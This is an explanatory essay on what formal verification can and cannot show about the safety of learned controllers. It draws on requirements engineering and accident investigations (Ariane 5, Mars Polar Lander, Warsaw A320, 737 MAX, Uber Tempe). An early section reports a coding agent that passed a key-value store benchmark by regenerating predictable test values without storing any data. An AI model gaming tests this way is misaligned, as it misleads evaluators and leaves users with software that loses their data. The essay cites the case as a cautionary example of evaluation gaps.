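# What mechanism-level verification can and cannot show about learned controller safety

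## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs select actions in a physical or software environment. It might steer a car, hold an aircraft's altitude, or operate a computer by typing commands and editing files. Its developers fit a large set of numbers, the model's weights, to data or to a score, instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule as they would for an ordinary control program. The weights determine what the controller will do, but an engineer can learn very little about its behaviour by reading them.

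Mechanism-level verification means checking that a particular part of a system (a chip, a program, a neural network, a safety monitor) meets its specification, which is a condition on that part's inputs and outputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, which testing rarely can. But people usually care about a claim like "this car will not hit pedestrians", which also involves things outside the part being checked. How far the check supports that claim depends on what else must be true for the claim to hold.

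### Controllers and what they act on

Control engineers use the term "plant" for the physical system that a controller acts on. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural network that holds an iron ball at a set height. The network receives the current state of the system and returns a control input, the ball moves, and the cycle repeats. The solver dReal confirmed that certain mathematical conditions hold throughout a region of states. Roughly, these conditions mean that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling until the ball reaches its target, so the ball has to settle there. The study used a numerical simulation of the ball, so the guarantee applies to a real ball only as far as the simulation's equations describe it.

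"The ball settles at the set height" is a closed-loop property, which means it depends on how the controller and plant affect each other over time. An open-loop property relates the network's input to its output in a single run, for example "whenever the ball is too low, the output increases the lifting force". A controller can have that open-loop property and still fail to make the ball settle if it pushes too hard each time.

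Closed-loop claims need a description of the plant. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a "neural feedback system" as a neural-network controller together with the starting states, equations of motion, disturbances to allow for, time step and horizon, goal states and unsafe states. People have to supply everything except the network. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) covers an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, and its method applies to "known" dynamics, meaning that the designer has the equations before the proof begins.

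Software usually has no equations of motion to start from. The controller here is an AI agent, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's program achieved a sixfold gain in throughput and passed every correctness test without storing anything. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on the fly, and anyone who had tried to save their own data would have lost it.

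Engineers can verify parts of the system in both settings. They can verify the network that holds up the ball, the chip it runs on, or the program the agent wrote, though a proof about that program doesn't cover what the agent will write next. They can also verify a runtime guard, a simpler component that checks a controller's actions during operation and can override them.

### Boehm's two questions

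Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. In 1984 Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" His formal definitions, which appear with these questions in lecture slides from UC Irvine, are narrower. Verification compares the products of one development phase with the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation evaluates the finished software for compliance with its software requirements.

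Later usage defines validation more broadly. In *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, Easterbrook (1996) defines verification as checking that software meets its specification, and validation as checking that the specification captures what the customer needs. Verification can be fairly objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation requires judgment about a real-world need and can be "extremely subjective". NASA's systems engineering handbook makes a similar distinction. Engineers verify a product by showing that it complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validate it by showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. The Singapore Consensus applies the same two definitions to AI safety.

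Easterbrook also remarks that the distinction is unimportant in practice, because engineers now treat the two as one discipline. That seems right for a project team that does both, but the distinction matters when somebody offers a verification result alone as evidence that a system is safe.

From here on, a requirement is a condition that should hold in the world, such as "the aircraft do not collide". NASA uses the word for written statements about a product, many of which would count as specifications in the sense given above.

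### What else has to be true

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the clearest account of how requirements and specifications fit together. Its example is a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo has two requirements: nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be able to enter. No programmer can implement either requirement directly, because the computer receives no signal when a visitor enters. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send two commands, lock and unlock.

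On their account, a specification may mention only events that the machine shares with its environment, and may constrain only events that the machine controls. Its conditions must refer only to what has already happened, since a program has no access to future events.

Deriving such a specification from the zoo's requirement takes facts about the turnstile. A visitor has to push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone through. Nobody can push a locked barrier. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so successive pushes are at least 760 milliseconds apart. If the software locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the last paid-for push, nobody gets in without paying. The specification includes this 760-millisecond deadline. The damping guarantee is a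 domain assumption, which is a statement about the environment that must be true for the specification to ensure that the requirement is met.

Writing W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by deduction from W and S together. (The letters vary. Jackson and Zave wrote E, for environment, where W stands here.) Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, stresses that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact that the argument leans on has to appear in W, where somebody can question it.

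We therefore have to check that the program meets S, that R follows from W and S, and that W is true. Checking the program against S settles only the first. Suppose the damping fluid leaks and the gap between pushes shrinks to 500 milliseconds. A second visitor can then get in on the same coin, even though the software still locks the barrier within the required 760 milliseconds. An engineer could not find this fault by inspecting the code or proving it correct. Jackson notes more generally that the results "may be disastrous" even when the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification.

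Jackson also worries that the words in a specification may not mean what readers think they mean. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that actuated the valve, and nobody had defined "shut" carefully enough to expose the difference between the current and the valve's position.

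Learned controllers make this harder. The requirement "brake whenever a pedestrian is ahead" is not a specification in Jackson and Zave's sense, because a specification can refer only to what the machine shares with its environment, and a controller that sees through a camera shares pixels rather than pedestrians. Nobody knows how to write a condition on pixels that picks out pedestrians and nothing else, which is a large part of why engineers train networks to do it. Yet *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that most verification techniques need a specification that reflects the requirements. Engineers can therefore often specify only a narrower condition for the network, and they must rely on W to connect that condition to the requirement.

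### A car that brakes correctly and crashes

The arithmetic of stopping a car shows the three checks coming apart. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle.

- R: the car does not hit the obstacle.
- S: when the sensor reports an obstacle 30 m away or nearer, the controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds.
- W: the sensor reports the obstacle at 30 m, the car is going no faster than 20 m/s, and full braking slows it at 8 m/s².

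With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

During the delay the car covers 20 × 0.2 = 4 m. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 400/16 = 25 m. The total is 29 m, so the car stops one metre short, and R follows from W and S.

Now the road is wet and full braking gives only 4 m/s². The car still travels 4 m during the delay, but braking takes 400/8 = 50 m, so it needs 54 m to stop. It reaches the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The code is correct in both cases. It applied full braking within 0.2 seconds, as S requires, and a proof that it always does so would still hold despite the crash. The assumption about the road was wrong. The margin was thin even on a dry road, since stopping in time requires at least 7.7 m/s² of braking, and at 8 m/s² the car can't stop in time if it is going faster than about 20.4 m/s.

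The deduction can also fail while every assumption is true. Suppose an engineer forgets the delay, calculates that braking takes 25 m, and sets the trigger at 26 m for margin. Even on a dry road, the car needs 29 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, again with code that meets its specification. Anyone who redid the calculation would catch this mistake, whereas catching the wet-road mistake requires knowledge of roads.

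There are a few ways to repair the design for wet roads, each of which adds an assumption. The controller could begin braking 54 m away, if the sensor's range is long enough. It could hold the car below about 14.7 m/s on wet roads, if it can detect that the road is wet. Or the manufacturer could restrict the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) to dry roads.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies Jackson and Zave's relation to a braking system with a learned component. A trained model detects pedestrians, and fixed logic applies the brakes when the model reports one within a safety threshold. The researchers used a driving simulator to vary the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, along with the weather. They found cases in which the car failed to brake appropriately, including cases with child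 pedestrians who appeared small, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. The fixed braking logic can be correct in all of these cases. The researchers do not claim to have found every failure, since the search covers only the factors they chose to vary.

They also distinguish between kinds of failure. They treat a scenario outside the operating domain as a breach of the assumptions, and they read failures in extreme fog as a sign that the team had defined the domain too broadly. This distinction is sensible, but a developer could misuse it by declaring after any crash that the conditions were out of bounds. Narrowing the domain to exclude fog makes the car safer only if something keeps the car from driving in fog.

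### The chain of claims

Anyone who concludes that a learned controller is safe because part of it has been verified is relying on five claims. The braking car illustrates each claim if its controller is a trained model.

| Claim | In the braking car | Kind of check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. This device ran this model | The car's computer ran the approved version of the controller | Verification |
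| 2. The model computes this function | On that computer, the controller gives the outputs that its mathematical description gives | Verification |
| 3. The function meets this specification | For every reading of 30 m or less, the output is full braking within 0.2 s | Verification |
| 4. The specification secures the requirement under stated assumptions | 4 m plus 25 m is less than 30 m, given 8 m/s² | Validation, by calculation or proof |
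| 5. The assumptions hold in use | The road really does allow 8 m/s² | Validation, by measurement and monitoring |

Evidence for claim 1 can come from attestation, a device's signed statement of what software or data it has loaded or run. Claim 2 is easy to overlook, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the chip running the network rounds its numbers. Proofs about neural networks mostly support claim 3, and they are useful only if the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it declares proved is true of the object it analyses.

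Claim 4 could arguably be called verification rather than validation. Its method is deduction, and a computer can check it, as with claim 3. A closed-loop proof about the iron ball covers part of claim 4, since it derives "the ball settles" from the network and the equations together. Claim 4 counts as validation here because it concerns whether meeting the specification would give people what they need. Calling it verification would not change anything about claim 5.

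Krentsel and colleagues make much the same division for software. What they call an evaluation gap occurs when an evaluator accepts a program that breaks its stated requirements under the stated model of the environment, and a sound proof can close that gap. The key-value store had two other gaps. It had a requirement gap, since nobody had written down that a store must keep the values its clients supply, and a model gap, since the benchmark's values were predictable and real ones are arbitrary. Fixing either would have left the other in place. They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either kind of gap is closed. How much this limits verification depends on how open the setting is. A turnstile maker can measure the damping and inspect it every month, and may end up with very good evidence for W. A company whose cars drive on public roads, or whose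 agents work on other people's computers, has a much longer list of assumptions and cannot inspect most of them.

The safety claim holds only if all five claims are true, and proving one does not reduce the doubt about another. Suppose an engineer allows one chance in 1,000 that each of claims 1 to 4 is false, and one in 20 that the car will meet a wet road. The chance that at least one of the five claims is false is at most 5.4%. A perfect proof of claim 3 lowers that limit to 5.3%.

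Behavioural evaluation judges a system by what it does in tests, simulation or use, so it checks the whole chain of claims together. A track test in the rain would expose the braking failure even if nobody had listed road friction as an assumption. But the engineers would not learn from the test which claim had failed, and the result would cover only that day's conditions.

Checking claim 5 also has no natural end point. A diagram from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, includes a question for the period after development: "Do we still have the right system?" The answer can change when tyres wear, software updates change the machines that an agent works on, or people move a proven part into a new product. NASA's guidance is that engineers should not rely on a part's record in its original application when they put it into a different system. The standard example is the first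 Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after its developers reused software from Ariane 4.

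## What went wrong when verified parts followed flawed specifications?

The software that brought down the first Ariane 5 shut itself off as its specification required, a failure that had never occurred on Ariane 4. Investigators have found similar patterns in the loss of a Mars lander, an Airbus accident and two Boeing crashes. Engineers had tested, reviewed or certified the part involved in each case, but investigators describe no mathematical proof of any of them. These accidents are famous partly because they illustrate specification failures so well, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, and none involved a learned component. They are useful because the official reports are detailed enough to show which assumption failed and what kind of check would have exposed it.

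### Ariane 5 and the number that did not fit

Ariane 5 measured its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the second if the first broke. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to a function that aligns the sensors before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation is meaningful only while the rocket is standing still, but it ran for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane's engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature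 once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality.

The function calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded this limit and the processor raised an error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did so first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct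 a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and broke up.

Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably still healthy. But a design error is present in both units. The Inquiry Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and observed that the rule had led to two healthy units being switched off.

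Engineers had looked for conversions that could overflow and found seven variables at risk. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true on Ariane 4, but the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

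In Jackson and Zave's terms, the limit on horizontal velocity was a domain assumption that nobody had written down. If an engineer had used Ariane 4's range of velocities to prove that the conversion never overflows, the proof would have been valid, but for Ariane 5 it would have been a correct deduction from a false premise. A proof attempt that assumed no limit would have failed at this conversion, and somebody would have had to state the limit and ask whether it held. A proof could have helped a lot, mainly by forcing people to make the assumption explicit.

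Testing could have found the fault too. The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously against environmental conditions, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have done this on the ground by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, and the Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure. Engineers also ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units were already fully qualified at equipment level. The system testers therefore relied on equipment tests whose specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced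 the failure.

### Le Lann's dissent

The Inquiry Board blamed the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 on "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, accepted the Board's account of the events but argued that the real faults were in system engineering, the work of turning a client's needs into a complete specification for each module. On this view, the programmers made no design errors that contributed to the failure and could not have been expected to guess what their specification left out.

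The argument depends on who sets a variable's range. A programmer can set it for a variable internal to the program, but horizontal velocity is a physical property of the rocket, so its range has to come from people who know how the rocket will fly. Le Lann reasons that if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have called it a hardware design error. Le Lann also argues that the flight would have failed even if engineers had proved every module correct against the specifications they had.

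Besides the missing velocity range, Le Lann identifies two faults in how the project captured its requirements. Nobody had specified that the alignment task should stop at lift-off, or how the inertial units might fail and how many might fail together. The designers implicitly assumed that at most one unit would fail and that it would go silent. Both failed, and they sent error messages that the main computer could not distinguish from flight data. More copies of the same unit would not have helped, because every copy would have had the same fault.

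Some of this disagreement is about labels. The Inquiry Board also reported the missing trajectory data and recommended that engineers put such data in their specifications and identify every implicit assumption in the code. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the findings, refers to "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software", which is fairly close to Le Lann's position. ESA's planned fixes, only some of which were changes to code, were to disable alignment after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the unit's electronics on real trajectories.

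Le Lann's main point, that proving the modules correct would not have saved the flight, seems right. The claim that nobody made a software design error is harder to accept, since engineers had examined this very variable and reached the wrong conclusion about it. However, the Board found that project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect.

Le Lann's proposed remedy is also a kind of proof. Before anyone builds the modules, system engineers would prove claim 4 in the chain of claims, that the whole system meets its requirements if every module meets its specification. Le Lann was developing a method of this kind and may have been optimistic about it, because the proof would still depend on somebody supplying the right range of velocities. For Ariane 5 this was reasonable to expect, since the project had the trajectory.

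### Mars Polar Lander and the missing sentence

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, and never made contact again. It sent no data during its descent, so no explanation of the loss can be confirmed from flight data. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) cites "compelling evidence" that the descent engines shut down too early, but lists six other plausible failure modes, including a heatshield failure and a landing site too rough to survive. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) concluded that the engines almost certainly shut down early if the lander reached the final, powered stage of its descent, but nobody can tell whether it got that far.

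The suspected fault is in the software that detected touchdown. It read a magnetic sensor on each of the lander's three legs every 10 milliseconds. Two consecutive readings of "touchdown" from any one leg counted as a landing, and would switch off the engines once the lander was within 40 metres of the surface. But the legs unfolded about a minute before the lander got that low, while it was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could briefly make a sensor signal touchdown.

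Whether a false signal produced two consecutive readings depended on how long it lasted. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never would, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, it also depended on when the signal started. If the start time is random, a signal of d milliseconds produces two readings with probability (d − 10)/10, or about 60% for a 16-millisecond signal. The JPL Special Review Board reported two unfolding tests on a similar lander, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest signal lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, and either would have been long enough to shut down the engines.

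The designers had included a check for broken sensors. At 40 metres the software looked for any sensor that was already signalling touchdown, and ignored it from then on. By then the false signal was long over, so the sensor passed as healthy. However, the software had stored the earlier detection and never cleared it. It now had a recorded touchdown from a healthy sensor below 40 metres, and this was all it needed to switch off the engines. The lander would have been falling at about 13 m/s. With gravity on Mars at about 3.7 m/s², a free fall of 40 metres increases that to

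√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s

or about 80 km/h, when the planned landing speed was 2.4 m/s.

The system-level requirements had included a protection against this. To keep the load on the processor constant, the software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, but it was not to use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). When engineers wrote the detailed software requirements, they carried over everything relevant except the restriction on using the data. The software still had to declare a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from any one good sensor. It did so, and nothing in the detailed requirements ruled out readings from a minute earlier.

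The code did, however, violate the system-level requirement. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani (2000), who chaired the JPL board, said that the software was meant to ignore touchdown signals from before the 40-metre point and that its developers had not implemented this properly. The same code therefore passes or fails verification depending on which document it is checked against. The system-level requirement did not mention false signals from the legs, so a programmer who read it would not have learned why the early signals had to be ignored.

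Engineers had several chances to find the problem, and the JPL Special Review Board describes how they missed them:

- A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. The team reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without discussing them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review.
- Tests of the individual software units checked the stated software requirements, from which the protection was missing.
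- Engineers tested what would happen if a sensor was stuck on permanently. The software handled this correctly, which gave them some confidence in it, but they did not test a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.
- In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This was the whole-system test that might have exposed the fault. Because of an error in a wiring drawing, the sensors were wired incorrectly and the software received no signal from them. Technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing up on the footpads now registered as a touchdown, but nobody repeated the unfolding test.

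JPL had one more chance to find the fault shortly before the landing. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. According to the JPL Special Review Board, the experts identified a premature touchdown signal as one possibility, but the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The fault came to light by accident. A test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down before the simulated landing.

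### Lufthansa 2904 and the meaning of "on the ground"

Like the designers of the lander, the designers of the Airbus A320 had to use signals from the landing gear to determine whether the vehicle was on the ground. The lander's software accepted a touchdown signal from a single leg, whereas some of the A320's brakes could not engage until there was evidence of touchdown from both sides of the aircraft.

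Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the A320 restricted when they could deploy. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing the shock absorbers took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The reversers required both shock absorbers to be compressed. The crew could not override these conditions, even in an emergency.

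On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, and the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw found in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

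The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kg, so the two shock absorbers together needed to carry at least 21% of its weight. They could not do so while the wings held up more than about four-fifths of it, and at this speed the wings still produced a lot of lift. The crew tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they did not work. The spoilers and reversers began to operate only when the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later, because they needed the wheels to be spinning fast enough. Standing water on the runway gave the tyres little grip. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

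The Commission found that the aircraft was serviceable. The aircraft had a valid certificate of airworthiness, and its landing logic worked as the designers intended, though the Commission's findings do not cover how Airbus had tested that logic. The faulty assumption was that an aircraft that has landed will quickly have weight on both main gears or wheels spinning on both sides. This is usually true, but here a fast landing, a bank to one side and a wet runway kept either condition from being met for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres.

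A rough calculation indicates how much the delay mattered. The crew selected full reverse thrust at 1,112 metres, when the aircraft was moving at 84 m/s and had about 1,690 metres of runway left. Once the brakes were working, it slowed at an average of about 2.1 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed 84²/(2 × 2.1), or about 1,700 metres, to stop. If all of the brakes had worked when the crew selected reverse, the aircraft would have stopped at about the end of the runway. This assumes the same average grip at the higher speed, which may be generous. The estimate suggests that the logic made a large difference to the outcome, but also that the landing had almost no margin to begin with.

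This fits with the Main Commission's finding that the crew's decisions and actions caused the accident. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, the aircraft touched down late and fast, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The Commission added that the braking logic had affected the crew's actions, as had the operations manual, which allowed the extra speed without explaining how to calculate the extra runway needed.

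To expose the problem, a test would have had to combine extra speed for windshear, a touchdown on one side, a tailwind and a wet runway, each unremarkable on its own. A test of the logic alone would take "both gears compressed" as an input, so it would never show how long a pilot might have to wait for that input. The Commission recommended that Airbus look into letting crews operate the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic. That would help in a landing like this one, but it would bring back some of the risk the logic was meant to prevent.

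### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. To meet the rules on how the controls must feel to a pilot in this situation, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 degrees after extending MCAS to flight at lower speeds.

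The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, one of the sensors on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off, MCAS responded in the same way, and 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical problem, while American investigators thought a bird had probably struck it. Both agreed that the false reading had triggered MCAS.

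In both crashes, MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high reading. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019), examined how Boeing had concluded that this was acceptable. Boeing had considered unintended MCAS activation and tested it with pilots in a simulator. Following regulators' guidance, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, and correct the stabilizer with the trim switches or cut off its motor. It therefore rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

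The rating affected the design because certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, but are less strict about a major one. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered a single sensor appropriate because of the assumptions about how pilots would behave and an incomplete review of the other effects in the cockpit. They also found that the design met all the certification requirements.

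The NTSB's most important finding was that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabilizer but not the sensor fault that would cause it. On a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots of the accident flights therefore had to deal with several problems at once, instead of the single one tested in the simulator, and had no indication that the problems shared a cause. The NTSB also examined the Lion Air aircraft's flight the day before the crash, when MCAS activated wrongly but the crew landed safely. That crew and the crews of the two accident flights all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

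The whole-system test is to make the angle-of-attack sensor fail in a simulator, let all the consequences reach the cockpit, and see what ordinary airline pilots do. Boeing had some evidence of trouble well before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents it submitted.

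The 737 MAX also had a verification failure, though not in MCAS. Boeing intended every aircraft to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but in the delivered software the alert worked only if the buyer had chosen an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, months after deliveries began, judged that it did not affect safety, and left the fix for a later software update. The alert did not appear on the Lion Air aircraft, and the Indonesian investigators listed its absence among the contributing factors. It would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped the mechanics and the earlier crew identify the bad sensor.

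### How much would proof have helped?

In each of these cases, engineers had the knowledge to see the danger, but that knowledge was missing from the specification or test plan used to check the part. The Ariane project had the rocket's trajectory. The lander's engineers had measured the false signals from its legs. Lufthansa's manual allowed the extra speed, and Boeing's engineers had designed the alerts that a bad sensor would set off. This is more hopeful than if the facts had been unknowable, and it supports the Inquiry Board's advice to write down every implicit assumption. However, hindsight makes it easy to pick out the one fact that mattered among thousands.

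The cases differ in how far verification, as well as the specification, had failed. Verification plainly failed for Mars Polar Lander, where the code broke a system-level requirement and engineers did not repeat an invalid test. It also failed for the alert on the 737 MAX, but not for MCAS itself. Whether it failed for Ariane is disputed, for the same reasons that Le Lann and the Inquiry Board disagree. Warsaw is the clearest case of a part that met its specification, and it is also the case where investigators gave the crew's role the most weight.

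They also differ in what a mathematical proof could have contributed. Trying to prove the right statement could have exposed the faults in both spacecraft. An attempt to prove that the lander's software ignores all touchdown signals from above 40 metres would have failed, because the software stored them. A proof that Ariane 5's inertial unit keeps running throughout the planned trajectory would have failed at the number conversion. In both cases, an engineer could have looked up the numbers or rules needed for the proof.

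At Warsaw, a proof could have established how long the brakes would stay locked for a given speed, bank and wind, but engineers would also have needed to know which combinations pilots fly in practice. For the 737 MAX, the central assumption was about how pilots respond when several alarms go off at once, which no one could have deduced from the aircraft's design. Boeing would have had to watch pilots in a simulator with all the alarms on.

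## What did investigations of self-driving car crashes find?

The question about the spacecraft and airliners also applies to self-driving cars, except that part of a self-driving car's system has learned its behaviour from data. Investigators have published enough detail to trace the faults in a fatal Uber crash in 2018, a Cruise crash in 2023, and a series of incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. In all three cases, much of the trouble came from how the cars used what they had perceived or predicted.

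### How the learned and written parts fit together

A typical driving system works in stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a record of where it has been. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and planning software chooses the car's path and speed. Companies usually train the perception software on labelled examples, and Cruise also used a deep-learning model for prediction. But engineers write many of the rules for acting on the results, such as how hard the car may brake or where it should stop after a collision.

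Engineers can introduce a specification flaw in either part, by training a network to predict the wrong thing or by writing a rule that calls for the wrong action. A flaw can also arise from how the two parts interact. For example, a rule for predicting someone's path might work only if the perception software keeps giving that person the same label. This is a domain assumption, like the damping in the zoo's turnstile, but it concerns another part of the same car. Engineers who check each part separately can easily miss it, because the perception team may have no requirement to keep labels stable and the rule may do exactly what its author intended.

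### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 mph (just under 20 m/s) and could have stopped in about 40 metres, even within the software's limits on braking.

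The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
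| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

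Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough, because the designers had not made the software assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing. The software could still predict from such a pedestrian's observed movement that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

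The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, its engineers had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt onset of braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, although the operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake up to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

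A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds gives an idea of what this cost. When the delay began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

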